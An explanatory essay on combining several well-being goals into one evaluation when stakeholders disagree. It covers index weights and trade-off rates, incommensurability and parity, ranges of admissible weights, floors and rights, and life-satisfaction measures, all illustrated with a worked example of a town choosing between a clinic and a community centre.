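# Whose Values Should Count When Stakeholders Disagree: Combining Many Well-Being Goals into One Evaluation

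## What is being added up, and where do value judgments enter?

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Governments, charities and aid agencies try to measure it because they have to choose between projects that improve lives in different ways, and a single number for each option makes the choice easier to make and defend. But the people these projects are meant to help rarely agree about what makes a life go well. Some want better housing, while others want company. Combining these goals into a single score requires giving each one a weight, whether or not anyone has argued for that weight.

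The phrase "for that person" limits well-being to what is good for someone, which leaves out other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good even if it is unclear whether giving it benefited the donor. So even a perfect measure of well-being would leave out some things that people care about.

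Philosophers and economists call the parts of well-being "goods". A subjective good depends on the person's feelings or judgments. The usual example is life satisfaction, a person's rating of their life as a whole, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. An objective good, such as health or education, is supposed to benefit a person whatever they feel about it. Whether both belong to well-being is an old dispute. According to the overview on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, subjective theorists hold that something is good for you only if you have a favourable attitude towards it, or would under ideal conditions, and objective theorists deny this.

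Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. It differs from disagreement between stakeholders, the people or groups whom a decision affects or who have a recognised claim to a say in it. Two stakeholders can both be pluralists with the same list of values and still disagree because one cares more about health and the other more about freedom.

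Experts run into the same difficulty. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators of progress to use alongside gross domestic product, the standard measure of economic output. They cover eight domains of present well-being, among other things, and range from household income and healthy life expectancy to life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. A government cannot determine from these indicators alone whether its country is better off overall when one rises and another falls. The group therefore also wanted a headline number, but its members could not agree on one after what it calls extensive deliberations.

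In *On dashboards and indicators*, Fleurbaey (2026), an economist who advised the UN group, argues that nobody who has to act can really stop at a dashboard. He reasons that if an official's decisions are consistent with one another, they reflect a ranking of the dashboard's dimensions, and some numerical formula represents that ranking. The official has therefore weighed the goods without stating the weights. This argument depends on the decisions being consistent. An official who decides case by case, or who cannot rank some pairs of options, need not be following any formula. But funding clinics and turning down parks year after year does imply a rough value for parks relative to clinics.

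### Two different sums

"Adding up well-being" can mean combining different goods within a single life or combining the well-being of different people, and people often confuse the two.

Decancq and Lugo's *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (2008) gives an example with two people. Ann has an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 90 years, while Bob has $2,000 and 50 years. To decide who is better off, an evaluator has to combine income and health within each person's life, then compare the results. A judgment that Ann is better off than Bob, or gains more than he does from some policy, is an interpersonal comparison. To decide what to do when a policy helps Ann and hurts Bob, the evaluator also needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns information about everybody's well-being or preferences into one ranking of outcomes.

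Adding up goods within one life differs from adding them up across people in who gets compensated. Someone who takes a well-paid job far from their friends bears the loss but also gets the gain. Whether the gain compensates for the loss is controversial even in this case. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that well-being marks out an area of life in which gaining one good compensates for losing another. He writes that giving up comfort now for health later still feels like a sacrifice. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a visit to the dentist feels more like weighing present pain against future pain. That reply doesn't work when a carer gains and a tenant loses, because the tenant gets nothing in return.

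Two people can therefore agree about one sum and disagree about the other. Both may think Bob is worse off than Ann, while only one gives Bob's gains extra weight for that reason. Fleurbaey accordingly treats comparing individuals and summarizing the whole distribution as two separate ethical choices.

The order in which goods and people are combined also matters. Many statistics average each good over the population first and then combine the averages. As Decancq and Lugo point out, looking at goods one at a time hides whether the same people do well or badly on all of them. A society in which the same people have all the wealth and all the health looks identical to one in which the rich are sick and the poor are well. An evaluator can see the difference only by combining the goods within each person's life before adding the lives together.

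### One formula, three choices

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, wrote down a general index that includes many existing indices as special cases. It deals with the sum within a life. Let *x* be the amount of a good that a person has, in natural units such as dollars or years, and let *s* be the same amount after conversion to a common scale. Each good has a weight *w*, and the weights add up to one. For *m* goods,

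Score = (w₁ × s₁^β + w₂ × s₂^β + … + wₘ × sₘ^β)^(1/β)

At β = 0 this expression breaks down, and a product takes its place:

Score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₘ^wₘ

Whoever uses the index has to choose the scaling, the number β (beta) and the weights. Ann and Bob show that any one of these choices can decide the outcome.

Dollars and years cannot be added directly, so the analyst must first rescale them. The analyst might divide each by its population median, place it between a minimum and a maximum, or take logarithms to keep extreme incomes from dominating the result. Decancq and Lugo divide by medians of $2,500 and 80 years. With equal weights and β = 1, Ann scores 0.76 and Bob 0.71. If everyone else becomes poorer and less healthy, so that the medians fall to $1,000 and 60 years, Bob leads by 1.42 to 1.25, even though nothing has changed for him or Ann.

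The number β determines how far one good can replace another. (Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − β).) At β = 1 the index is an ordinary weighted average, so a large enough gain in one good always makes up for a loss of another, at a constant rate in scaled units. At β = 0 it is a geometric average, and with equal weights a one per cent fall in one scaled good needs a one per cent rise in the other. As β approaches minus infinity, the score falls to the level of the person's worst good, and gains in other goods cannot make up for a loss in that one. Low values of β therefore favour balanced lives. With the original medians and equal weights, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 is enough to put Bob ahead, by 0.71 to 0.68, because Ann's low income now lowers her score more. One drawback of the geometric average is that a person with zero on any one good scores zero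 overall, however well the rest of their life goes.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. In the first set-up, raising the weight on income from one half to three quarters puts Bob ahead again, 0.76 to 0.58. This also happens with real data. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 analysis in which Richard Becker and colleagues ranked 329 American metropolitan areas on standard measures such as climate, health and security. By changing only the weights, they could put any one of 134 areas first, or any one of 150 last. Fifty-nine areas were in both groups.

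All of this assumes that the analyst can measure each good comparably between people. That seems fairly safe for life expectancy, but one person's life satisfaction score of 7 may not mean the same as another's. Fleurbaey raises the same doubt about scores from different times and places.

### When a weight is a price, and when it isn't

It is natural to read equal weights as the claim that two goods matter equally. The quantity that actually carries such a claim is the trade-off rate: how much of one good makes up for the loss of one unit of another at the same overall score. To find it, work out how much the score rises with a little more of good 1, do the same for good 2, and divide. In the general index the overall score cancels, which leaves

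Trade-off rate = (w₁ / w₂) × (s₁′ / s₂′) × (s₂ / s₁)^(1 − β)

This is the number of units of good 2 that replace one unit of good 1. Here s′ is the rise in the scaled value when the person gets one more natural unit.

Only the first factor contains the weights. The last factor drops out for every life only when β = 1, and the middle one drops out only if one natural unit of each good moves that good's scale by the same amount. When both conditions hold, the trade-off rate is the ratio of the weights. Otherwise the rate differs from that ratio and may be one that no one chose.

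In the first comparison of Ann and Bob, the weights were equal, but the index treated a dollar as worth only 80/2,500, or 0.032, of a year of life expectancy. That put the price of a year at about $31. After the medians fell, the price was about $17, even though the weights had not changed.

The same thing happens in official statistics. The Human Development Index is a UN measure that combines income, health and education, and the version that Decancq and Lugo examined in 2010 gave the three equal weights. Income entered as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counted for less in a rich country than in a poor one. An extra year of life expectancy was therefore worth nearly $7,000 per head in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. Probably nobody would defend that ratio as a value judgment, but anyone who ranked countries by the index was using it.

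### The clinic and the community centre

Suppose a town can pay for a clinic or a community centre but not both. Analysts have scored each project from 0 to 1 on living conditions, an objective good, and on life satisfaction, a subjective one. The scores describe the life of a typical resident once the project is running, so we can leave aside for now how to add up well-being across people. The clinic gets 0.8 on living conditions and 0.4 on life satisfaction. The community centre gets 0.5 and 0.6.

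Let w be the weight on living conditions and 1 − w the weight on life satisfaction. With an ordinary average, the clinic scores 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) and the centre scores 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w). The clinic scores higher when 0.5w > 0.2, or w > 0.4.

With a geometric average, the clinic scores higher when 0.8^w × 0.4^(1 − w) exceeds 0.5^w × 0.6^(1 − w). This simplifies to 1.6^w > 1.5^(1 − w), and taking logarithms gives w > ln 1.5 / (ln 1.6 + ln 1.5), or about 0.46.

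The three groups with a stake in the decision disagree about w. Tenants put it at 0.3, carers at 0.35 and health workers at 0.7. The mean is 0.45, which falls in the narrow gap between the two thresholds.

| Weight on living conditions | Clinic, ordinary average | Centre, ordinary average | Clinic, geometric average | Centre, geometric average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 (tenants) | 0.520 | 0.570 | 0.492 | 0.568 |
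| 0.35 (carers) | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.510 | 0.563 |
| 0.45 (mean) | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.553 |
| 0.70 (health workers) | 0.680 | 0.530 | 0.650 | 0.528 |

Under either formula, tenants and carers prefer the centre and health workers prefer the clinic. The choice of formula changes the result only at the compromise weight. At that weight, the clinic scores highest on the ordinary average, even though tenants and carers, two of the three groups, rank it second.

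The trade-off rates explain the split. At w = 0.45, the ordinary average always treats one point of living conditions as worth 0.82 points of life satisfaction. Under the geometric average, the rate depends on the resident's current scores. It is 0.98 at the centre's scores and 0.41 at the clinic's. Living conditions count for less at the clinic because they are already good there, while satisfaction is low.

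The choice of scale can distort the result just as much. Suppose the analysts had measured life satisfaction against a benchmark twice as demanding, so that the two projects scored 0.2 and 0.3 on it. Under the ordinary average, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and all three groups' stated weights now favour the clinic. To express the same priorities as before, the tenants would have to lower their weight from 0.3 to about 0.18. The threshold under the geometric average does not change. This follows from a result by the economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch, reported by Decancq and Lugo, that only the geometric average in this family gives a ranking that stays the same when each good is multiplied by its own constant. Moving a scale's zero point can still change the ranking. Asking people for their weights before telling them the scale is therefore close to meaningless.

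### Where someone's values get in

Somebody has to make each of the decisions below, and data alone cannot settle any of them.

1. Whose lives count. The town has to decide about commuters who would use the clinic but live elsewhere. More broadly, Fleurbaey allows for a population that is "human and possibly non-human", and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants measures of progress to consider the needs of future generations.

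2. Which goods count. A good that the analyst leaves out has a weight of zero. The UN group preferred indicators that many countries already collect, a sensible rule that also gives zero weight to whatever statistical offices have not yet got round to measuring.

3. Which measurement stands for a good. Security could mean the homicide rate or the share of people who feel safe walking alone after dark, and fear need not fall when crime does. The UN group kept both.

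4. What the scale compares people with: their neighbours, a fixed target, or the best result on record.

5. How far a gain in one good can excuse a bad result in another, which is the choice of β.

6. The weights, and who supplies them. Some analysts derive weights from statistical patterns in the data, but the UN group warns that the value judgments are then still there and merely implicit. Averaging the weights of several groups takes a further decision. The figure of 0.45 counts tenants, carers and health workers equally, and would change if the town counted heads instead.

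7. How to add up the lives. Even an index that combines nothing but average income and inequality needs a judgment about how much inequality matters, and the UN group could not point to any agreed method for making it.

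## Can conflicting values be put on one scale, and what can be done if they cannot?

Every choice in the index formula rests on the assumption that some weights are correct. Some philosophers doubt this. They think that health, freedom and company are good in such different ways that no trade-off rate between them is correct, which would leave an analyst with no right weights to find.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made the classic case that basic values conflict. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) begins with disagreement about the ends of life, arguing that when people agree on ends, only technical questions about means remain. A correct common scale would make the dispute between tenants and health workers technical too, because someone could settle it by measuring the goods and applying the scale. Berlin did not think political life was like that. He was ready to give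 up some or even all of his freedom to avoid glaring inequality or widespread misery, but he insisted that he would then have less freedom, however much equality he gained.

Choosing one value over another can involve a real loss even when the two share a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites the philosopher James Griffin's warning that people often mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. For example, someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. The vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate, but they had no trouble ranking the options. Regret is some evidence that values are plural, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody can rank them.

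### Lacking a unit and lacking a comparison

Two values are incommensurable when they lack a common unit, and two options are incomparable when no comparison between them holds. Writers often treat these as the same. The philosopher Ruth Chang complains that "incommensurable" covers a jumble of loosely related ideas (Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Her complaint is fair, since the legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses the two words interchangeably, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

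Two goods can be compared even without a common unit. Restoring a child's sight, for example, clearly does more good than repainting a bus shelter. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that we can almost always compare a poor example of one kind of good with an excellent example of another. This matters because choosing between two projects requires only a ranking, while a weighted score requires a common unit. Comparison is hard when both options are good but in very different ways.

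### The small-improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, and that seems wrong.

Chang states the argument in general form, where A is a career as a corporate lawyer, B is a career as a philosopher, and A+ is the same legal career with an extra $1,000.

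1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

None of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) then holds between A and B. The same could happen with the town's two projects. Suppose that residents, after long thought, judge neither the clinic nor the community centre better, and the builder then offers £1,000 worth of nicer chairs for the clinic's waiting room at no charge. Few residents would say that the chairs make the clinic the better project. But an index with exact weights that had scored the two projects equally would now rank the clinic higher.

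One objection is that we may not know which option is better, and perhaps all that anyone can rationally say about a hard comparison is "I'm not sure". Chang's first answer uses a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

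Chang admits that careers and public projects are not like that, so she also describes a committee comparing two philosophers for a post. The members read everything, consult widely, argue, and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for that conclusion, and that anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. This example is weaker than the coffee case, because careful people may share a habit of saying "neither" when they are tired of arguing.

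Her last answer does not rely on particular examples. For two very different careers, X and Y, a large enough raise in X's salary would make X better than Y, and a large enough cut would make it worse. If we assume that a single dollar can never turn X from worse than Y into better than Y, then at some salary in between, X is neither better nor worse. The two cannot be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn X from worse to better, which we assumed it cannot do.

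The argument is valid, but anyone who believes in exact weights will reject its supposition, because with exact weights a dollar does sometimes change which option is better. The argument shows how odd that belief is for careers and dollars, but doesn't refute it.

Other critics say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. On this view it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, and the small-improvement argument is evidence of vagueness rather than incommensurability. The philosopher John Broome makes the stronger claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument rests on a principle about comparatives to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. The simpler case for vagueness does not depend on that principle. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so these critics see no need to add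 something more mysterious.

This dispute matters less to an evaluator than it seems. More research might produce the missing weight if the trouble is ignorance, but not if it is vagueness or a real gap in the values. Residents deliberating about the clinic cannot reliably tell which of these they face, and in all three cases, scores of 0.546 and 0.553 imply more precision than anyone has.

### On a par

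Raz took the small-improvement argument to show that some options are incomparable. Chang objects that this conclusion assumes "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", which holds when two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse in one respect at each step, until it ends with the dreadful Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang's key premise is that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Applied at each step from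 Talentlessi back to Michelangelo, this premise implies that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since Mozart is not more creative, less creative or exactly as creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

This argument looks much like the puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so that a single grain must be a heap. Chang saw the resemblance and replied that "comparable" is probably not vague, since things are not more or less comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the argument does depend on vagueness. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, suspects that the key premise already assumes the conclusion. Both objections seem strong to anyone who did not find the premise obvious, but they count only against the fourth relation. The small-improvement argument, which is the one that counts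 against using a single score, does not depend on that relation.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is easier to apply to stakeholders. One option is better than another if you are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if you are rationally permitted to prefer either. If the clinic and the centre are on a par, tenants and health workers can hold opposite preferences without either group being mistaken, and more evidence about the projects may not lead them to agree.

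The town still has to build something. On one standard view, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, which rules out both projects. The economist Amartya Sen proposes a weaker test, that the chosen option must not be worse than any alternative, and both projects pass it. Chang takes a middle position, holding that reason can support a choice between options that are on a par but not between options that are incomparable. Sen's test seems more useful for a council, which has to spend its budget whether or not philosophers accept parity.

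### Does every choice reveal a trade-off?

Economists reply that people already choose between health and companionship, and officials between clinics and parks, and that each choice implies how much one is worth relative to the other. Weighting all goals equally to avoid choosing weights also implies trade-offs between them.

A single choice is weak evidence of the council's weights, though. Suppose the council picks the clinic. Its weight on living conditions was at least 0.4 if it used the ordinary average, or at least about 0.46 if it used the geometric average. Even this lower limit depends on a formula that the council may never have had in mind. A long run of consistent choices would narrow down the weight.

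If the weight narrowed down to exactly 0.52, we would know something about the council, but not whether the weight was right. The council in the next town might be just as consistent and reveal a weight of 0.35, and we couldn't tell from their consistency which council was right. Fleurbaey's argument that consistent decisions reflect a ranking is sound, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Likewise, the Human Development Index implied a price for a year of life in every country, but this was no reason to accept that price.

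Raz describes a case in which it seems wrong to infer a price at all. Someone offers you a lot of money to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. Raz denies that your indignation means your spouse's company is worth more than the money. If it did, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he doesn't think they would be. He thinks that kind of relationship requires refusing to compare the two. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Even if Raz is right about marriage, his point probably doesn't apply to a budget, because people can benefit from clinics and parks without believing that the two can't be compared.

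The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that some comparisons, such as a ranking of every work of art ever made, have no truth value because making them serves no practical purpose. Her argument also doesn't cover the town, which has a practical purpose for its comparison. Reiff argues more radically in *Incommensurability and moral value* that incommensurability is a presupposition rather than a theory about value, and that we are free to adopt it or not, depending on the kind of morality we want. If he is right, no pattern of choices could settle whether values are incommensurable.

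The economists' reply contains a good practical warning. Suppose the council thinks neither project is better and feels free to switch. It drops the planned centre for the clinic, then later drops the clinic for a slightly smaller centre, which seems no worse than the clinic. Each step seems permissible, but the town ends up with a worse version of what it had at the start. Broome answers that when the council chooses the clinic over the centre, it also chooses the clinic over every lesser centre, and it should stick to that unless it is prepared to disown the first decision. A council can therefore avoid this outcome by keeping to its past decisions, and it doesn't need the correct trade-off rate to do so.

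### Rankings that hold at every admissible weight

Sen proposes that evaluators use a range of weights, covering every set that someone could reasonably hold, instead of looking for a single set. According to Decancq and Lugo, he and James Foster wrote in 1997 that we are unlikely to arrive at a unique set and can often agree on judgments without one. One option ranks above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. Every other pair stays unranked, so the result is a partial ordering.

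With two goods and an ordinary average this takes very little work. If option A scores a₁ and a₂ on the two goods and option B scores b₁ and b₂, A's lead over B is

Lead = w × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − w) × (a₂ − b₂)

This is a straight line in w, so if A leads at both ends of the range, it leads everywhere in between. With more goods, the evaluator checks the corners of the admissible region instead.

In the town, tenants give living conditions a weight of 0.3 and health workers give them 0.7, so the weight can range from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose three more projects are also proposed: a mobile clinic, a specialist medical unit, and a building that a small clinic and some community groups would share.

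| Project | Living conditions | Life satisfaction | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Community centre | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.530 |
| Mobile clinic | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.455 | 0.595 |
| Specialist unit | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.395 | 0.655 |
| Shared building | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.536 | 0.584 |

The clinic and the centre stay unranked because each scores higher at one end of the range of weights. The mobile clinic scores lower than the clinic at every weight, even outside the range, because it is worse on both goods. The town can therefore drop the mobile clinic without anyone changing their view of what makes life go well.

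The specialist unit beats the clinic on living conditions and would win overall at any weight above 0.8. But nobody in the town goes that high, so it drops out too. Comparing the two goods without the range of weights could not have ruled it out.

The shared building beats the clinic only when w is below about 0.36 and beats the centre only when w is above about 0.45, so no weight ranks it first. An evaluator using any single set of weights would therefore reject it. A partial ordering keeps it because neither rival beats it across the whole range of weights. Once the mobile clinic and the specialist unit are eliminated, all three stakeholder groups rank it second. Whether it is a sensible compromise or a mediocre building cannot be determined from the scores, but the council would probably want to know about the option.

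Real data can leave a lot unranked. In the 1987 rankings of 329 American metropolitan areas by Becker and colleagues, 134 areas could come first, depending on the weights. People usually cite this, rightly, as a warning about rankings, but it also means that the other 195 areas could not come first under any of the weights, and 104 of those could not come last either. Someone looking for the best place to live could rule out more than half the list before deciding whether climate matters more than safety.

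How much stays unranked depends on how wide the range of weights is and how strongly the goods are correlated. Decancq and Lugo cite work by Foster and colleagues showing that the exact weights matter less when the correlation is strong. If healthy countries are nearly always rich and educated too, most weights will give much the same order. Other researchers, including Sweden's statistical office, have drawn many sets of weights at random and reported how often each country came first. These percentages give more detail than calling countries "unranked", but they depend on how the researchers draw the weights. Drawing them evenly treats every set of weights as equally reasonable, which is a value judgment.

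Somebody also has to decide which weights are admissible. Widening the range can remove rankings but never add any, so a single admissible weight can block a ranking that all the others support. If one resident insists on 0.95 and the council admits that weight, the specialist unit can no longer be ruled out. The council would need a reason to exclude the resident's weight. Still, it has less to settle than before, because choosing between the clinic and the centre on the ordinary average only requires knowing whether the weight is above or below 0.4. If people also disagree about which average to use, then under both averages any range wholly below 0.4 favours the centre and any range wholly above about 0.46 favours the clinic.

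Stakeholders' disagreement about weights can leave two options unranked, so an unranked pair does not always show that the values themselves cannot be compared. The town's partial ordering reproduces the small-improvement pattern exactly. If the clinic's life satisfaction rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the improved clinic beats the original at every weight but remains unranked against the centre. Yet each stakeholder group has a complete ranking. The clinic and the centre are unranked because the groups disagree, and they would remain so even if one group had the correct weights.

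It isn't parity either. If the clinic's life satisfaction rose to 0.47, the two projects would still be unranked, but at 0.48 the clinic would win at every weight in the range. A small change in one respect can therefore make unranked projects ranked, which cannot happen between very different things under Chang's key premise. For this reason, she excludes cases where a rule produces the incomparability. Her example is the rule that one state of society beats another only if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Chang also argues, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, that no representation of values as intervals can capture parity. An evaluator can use a weight range to handle disagreement without taking a view on whether parity exists.

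### Floors and rights

An evaluator can also refuse some trade-offs outright. Griffin describes two ways one value might outrank another. The stronger is trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. That is hard to believe about most goods. If a council thought health trumped company, it would have to spend all it could on preventing sore throats before it paid for a single bench where people could meet. Griffin's weaker version, which he calls discontinuity, is that *enough* of one good outranks any amount of another, and this is more plausible.

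Evaluators can apply the weaker version by setting a minimum level, or floor, for some goods. They drop every option that leaves people below a floor and rank the rest. In the town, a floor of 0.55 on living conditions removes the centre. A floor of 0.45 on life satisfaction removes everything except the centre and the shared building. With both floors, only the shared building remains, which is the only project that no set of weights would have ranked first.

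So floors can have a large effect on the result, and the value judgment now lies in where the cut-off is set. A project scoring 0.54 is rejected however good it is in other ways, while one scoring 0.55 stays in with no penalty for its low score. Because the scores here describe a typical resident, the floors also don't protect people who are far worse off. And sometimes no affordable option clears every floor, so the evaluator needs a second rule for choosing which floor to breach.

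Evaluators can also easily announce a floor and then use a formula that does not enforce it. Decancq and Lugo give an example from the UN's 2005 Human Development Report, which stated that gains in areas such as income cannot compensate for losses linked to life expectancy. But the report's index averaged the scaled scores, so a large enough rise in income could always make up for a fall in life expectancy.

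Rights limit an evaluation differently, because they concern what others may do to a person, regardless of how much of each good that person ends up with. Berlin attributes to Locke and Mill in England, and to Constant and Tocqueville in France, the view that there is a minimum area of personal freedom which nobody may violate. They held that without it a person cannot develop enough to pursue, or even conceive of, the ends that people hold good. They also accepted that the law must limit freedom, so they protected only a core of it. If the clinic's site required forcing families out of their homes, a council that counted protection from such removal as part of the core would reject the site before scoring it, even if the families would score well in their new flats.

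Governments already use something like floors. For significant proposals, UK departments must follow the *Green Book* (2026), the government's guidance on appraisal, which means comparing options before spending public money. Officials start with a long list of options and test each against the proposal's objectives and "critical success factors", which typically include affordability. An option that fails to achieve the objectives must not reach the shortlist, whatever its other benefits. The only exception is carrying on as before, which is kept as a benchmark. Ministers and other decision makers set the objectives, so they do much of the weighing of values before the appraisal starts.

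### Dashboards, indices and the unstated weight

Alternatively, the evaluator can report each good separately and leave out the total. This appeals to pluralists because it shows living conditions and life satisfaction side by side, in their own units, without treating them as the same kind of thing.

Fleurbaey wants officials to have both a dashboard and an index, and he argues that the index should come first. Officials with only a dashboard end up weighing the goods anyway, while an index alone doesn't show them why the number fell or what to do about it. Analysts who begin by listing domains have no theory of how the domains fit together, so when somebody asks for a total they fall back on a convenient convention, such as the equal weights in the Human Development Index. If they begin with an account of what makes a life go well and how to add up lives, that account determines what the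 dashboard should contain. They can then break the total down in several ways, for instance into the average and the inequality around it, or into the contributions of health and income.

That is good advice for people who share a theory. Because people in a pluralist society hold different theories, Fleurbaey concludes that it should publish several indices, each with its own dashboard. He considers four schools of thought. Average life satisfaction would be enough for utilitarians. Egalitarians would look at the living conditions of the worst off, and meritocrats at the opportunities of people who share the same background. A simple libertarian index would track the share of market income people have left after taxes and benefits.

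But four indices amount to another dashboard. A tax rise that pays for clinics could raise the utilitarian index and lower the libertarian one. Fleurbaey's own argument then applies again, because an official who acts consistently must be weighing the schools against each other. When all four indices agree, the official has a partial ordering across theories, just as the town had one across weights, but when they disagree, somebody still has to choose. Fleurbaey also limits the list to "reasonable" schools, leaving out inconsistent views and those based on racism and the like. Few would object to that, but it is a decision about whose values count, and it comes before any statistics.

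The Green Book combines a headline number with a table. Officials express costs and benefits in pounds where they can, then calculate summary figures such as the benefit-cost ratio, the benefits produced for each pound of cost. The UK government lets them use these figures for an initial ranking of options but says that a single metric is not enough to judge value for money. Officials must also consider effects they cannot express in pounds, such as those on national security, along with risk, the effect on public finances, and who gains and who loses. They must not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold. Even a ratio below one can be acceptable if the unmonetised benefits are large enough, although such proposals should get rigorous scrutiny. Decision makers choose how to balance all this in each case.

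The objection to dashboards applies here, because two ministers could read the same table, reach opposite decisions and both be following the guidance. Neither would have written down how much national security makes up for a poor ratio, and the answer might change with the next proposal or under pressure from lobbyists. Anyone who builds an index at least has to commit to a number, which others can challenge.

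But an index is less open than that suggests. Fleurbaey quotes the report on measuring progress led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which found that the makers of composite indices often publish their weights very clearly but seldom spell out or defend the value judgments those weights imply. For example, anyone can look up that an index gives income a weight of one third, but it takes some algebra to work out how much income the index treats as equal to a year of life.

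The Green Book contains a partial remedy called a switching value, which is how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile. Officials can use it for benefits they cannot price. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the clinic costs £10 million and has monetised benefits of £8 million, and that its main unmonetised benefit is the reassurance of having a doctor nearby. For the clinic to break even, that reassurance must be worth at least £2 million, or £500 for each of 4,000 residents over the life of the project. Officials can then explain whether £500 is likely, given past evidence, without knowing what the reassurance is really worth, and a resident who thinks £500 is absurd can dispute the figure.

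The threshold of 0.4 can be used in the same way for the choice between the clinic and the centre. A council that used the ordinary average could publish the scores on both goods, the range of weights its stakeholders hold, and the weight at which the decision changes. If it then chose the clinic, it would be committed to giving living conditions at least 0.4 of the total weight. The tenants, who give them 0.3, would know that they disagreed with the council about this weight.

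## Should well-being be judged by people's reports, their preferences or a list of goods?

The town's analysts counted both living conditions and life satisfaction, and left the stakeholders to argue about the weights. Some residents would reject that starting point. One might think only satisfaction matters, so a dry flat helps people only if it makes them more satisfied. Another might think a damp flat is bad for a child however the child feels about it. Before anyone can set weights, the council needs to decide what would show that a resident's life is going well.

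Following Derek Parfit, philosophers usually distinguish three theories of well-being, which Plant (2025) explains in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* Hedonism holds that well-being is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what you want. Objective list theories hold that it consists of several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, at least some of which are objective.

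Policy evaluators have four main ways to measure well-being, which don't match these theories exactly. They can ask people to rate their lives, combine ratings of several dimensions, ask people to trade one good against another, or check people's lives against a list of goods.

### One question about a whole life

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to a similar question, the Cantril ladder, where people rate their lives between the worst and the best possible life for them.

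Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best* that a single question lets respondents weigh the parts of their lives themselves. A tenant who cares most about company and a nurse who cares most about health can each answer by their own standards, so no analyst has to decide how much company is worth in units of health. They add that policymakers need a single goal to compare options, and that everyone understands the result.

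People's answers to questions about their satisfaction seem to be informative. Helliwell and colleagues cite research in which life satisfaction predicted election results better than economic measures did. Plant reports that 96 to 99 per cent of people answer such questions in surveys, and that people who are more dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that most people have no settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, so any overall verdict is largely arbitrary even from their own point of view. Plant replies that this misses the appeal of the approach, because if people are the authorities on their own lives, they can add things up however they like.

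That reply works better for the theory than for the survey. Suppose a tenant would rate her life 8 after thinking about her friends and 6 after thinking about her rent. She may be entitled to either answer, but the council can't learn much from whichever one it gets. In *Well-Being and Pluralism*, Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020) mention this sensitivity to context among the weaknesses of life satisfaction. They also doubt that the life satisfaction question is as democratic as its defenders believe, because nobody asks respondents what well-being means to them, and respondents can't reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied with, like a product.

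### From a survey answer to pounds

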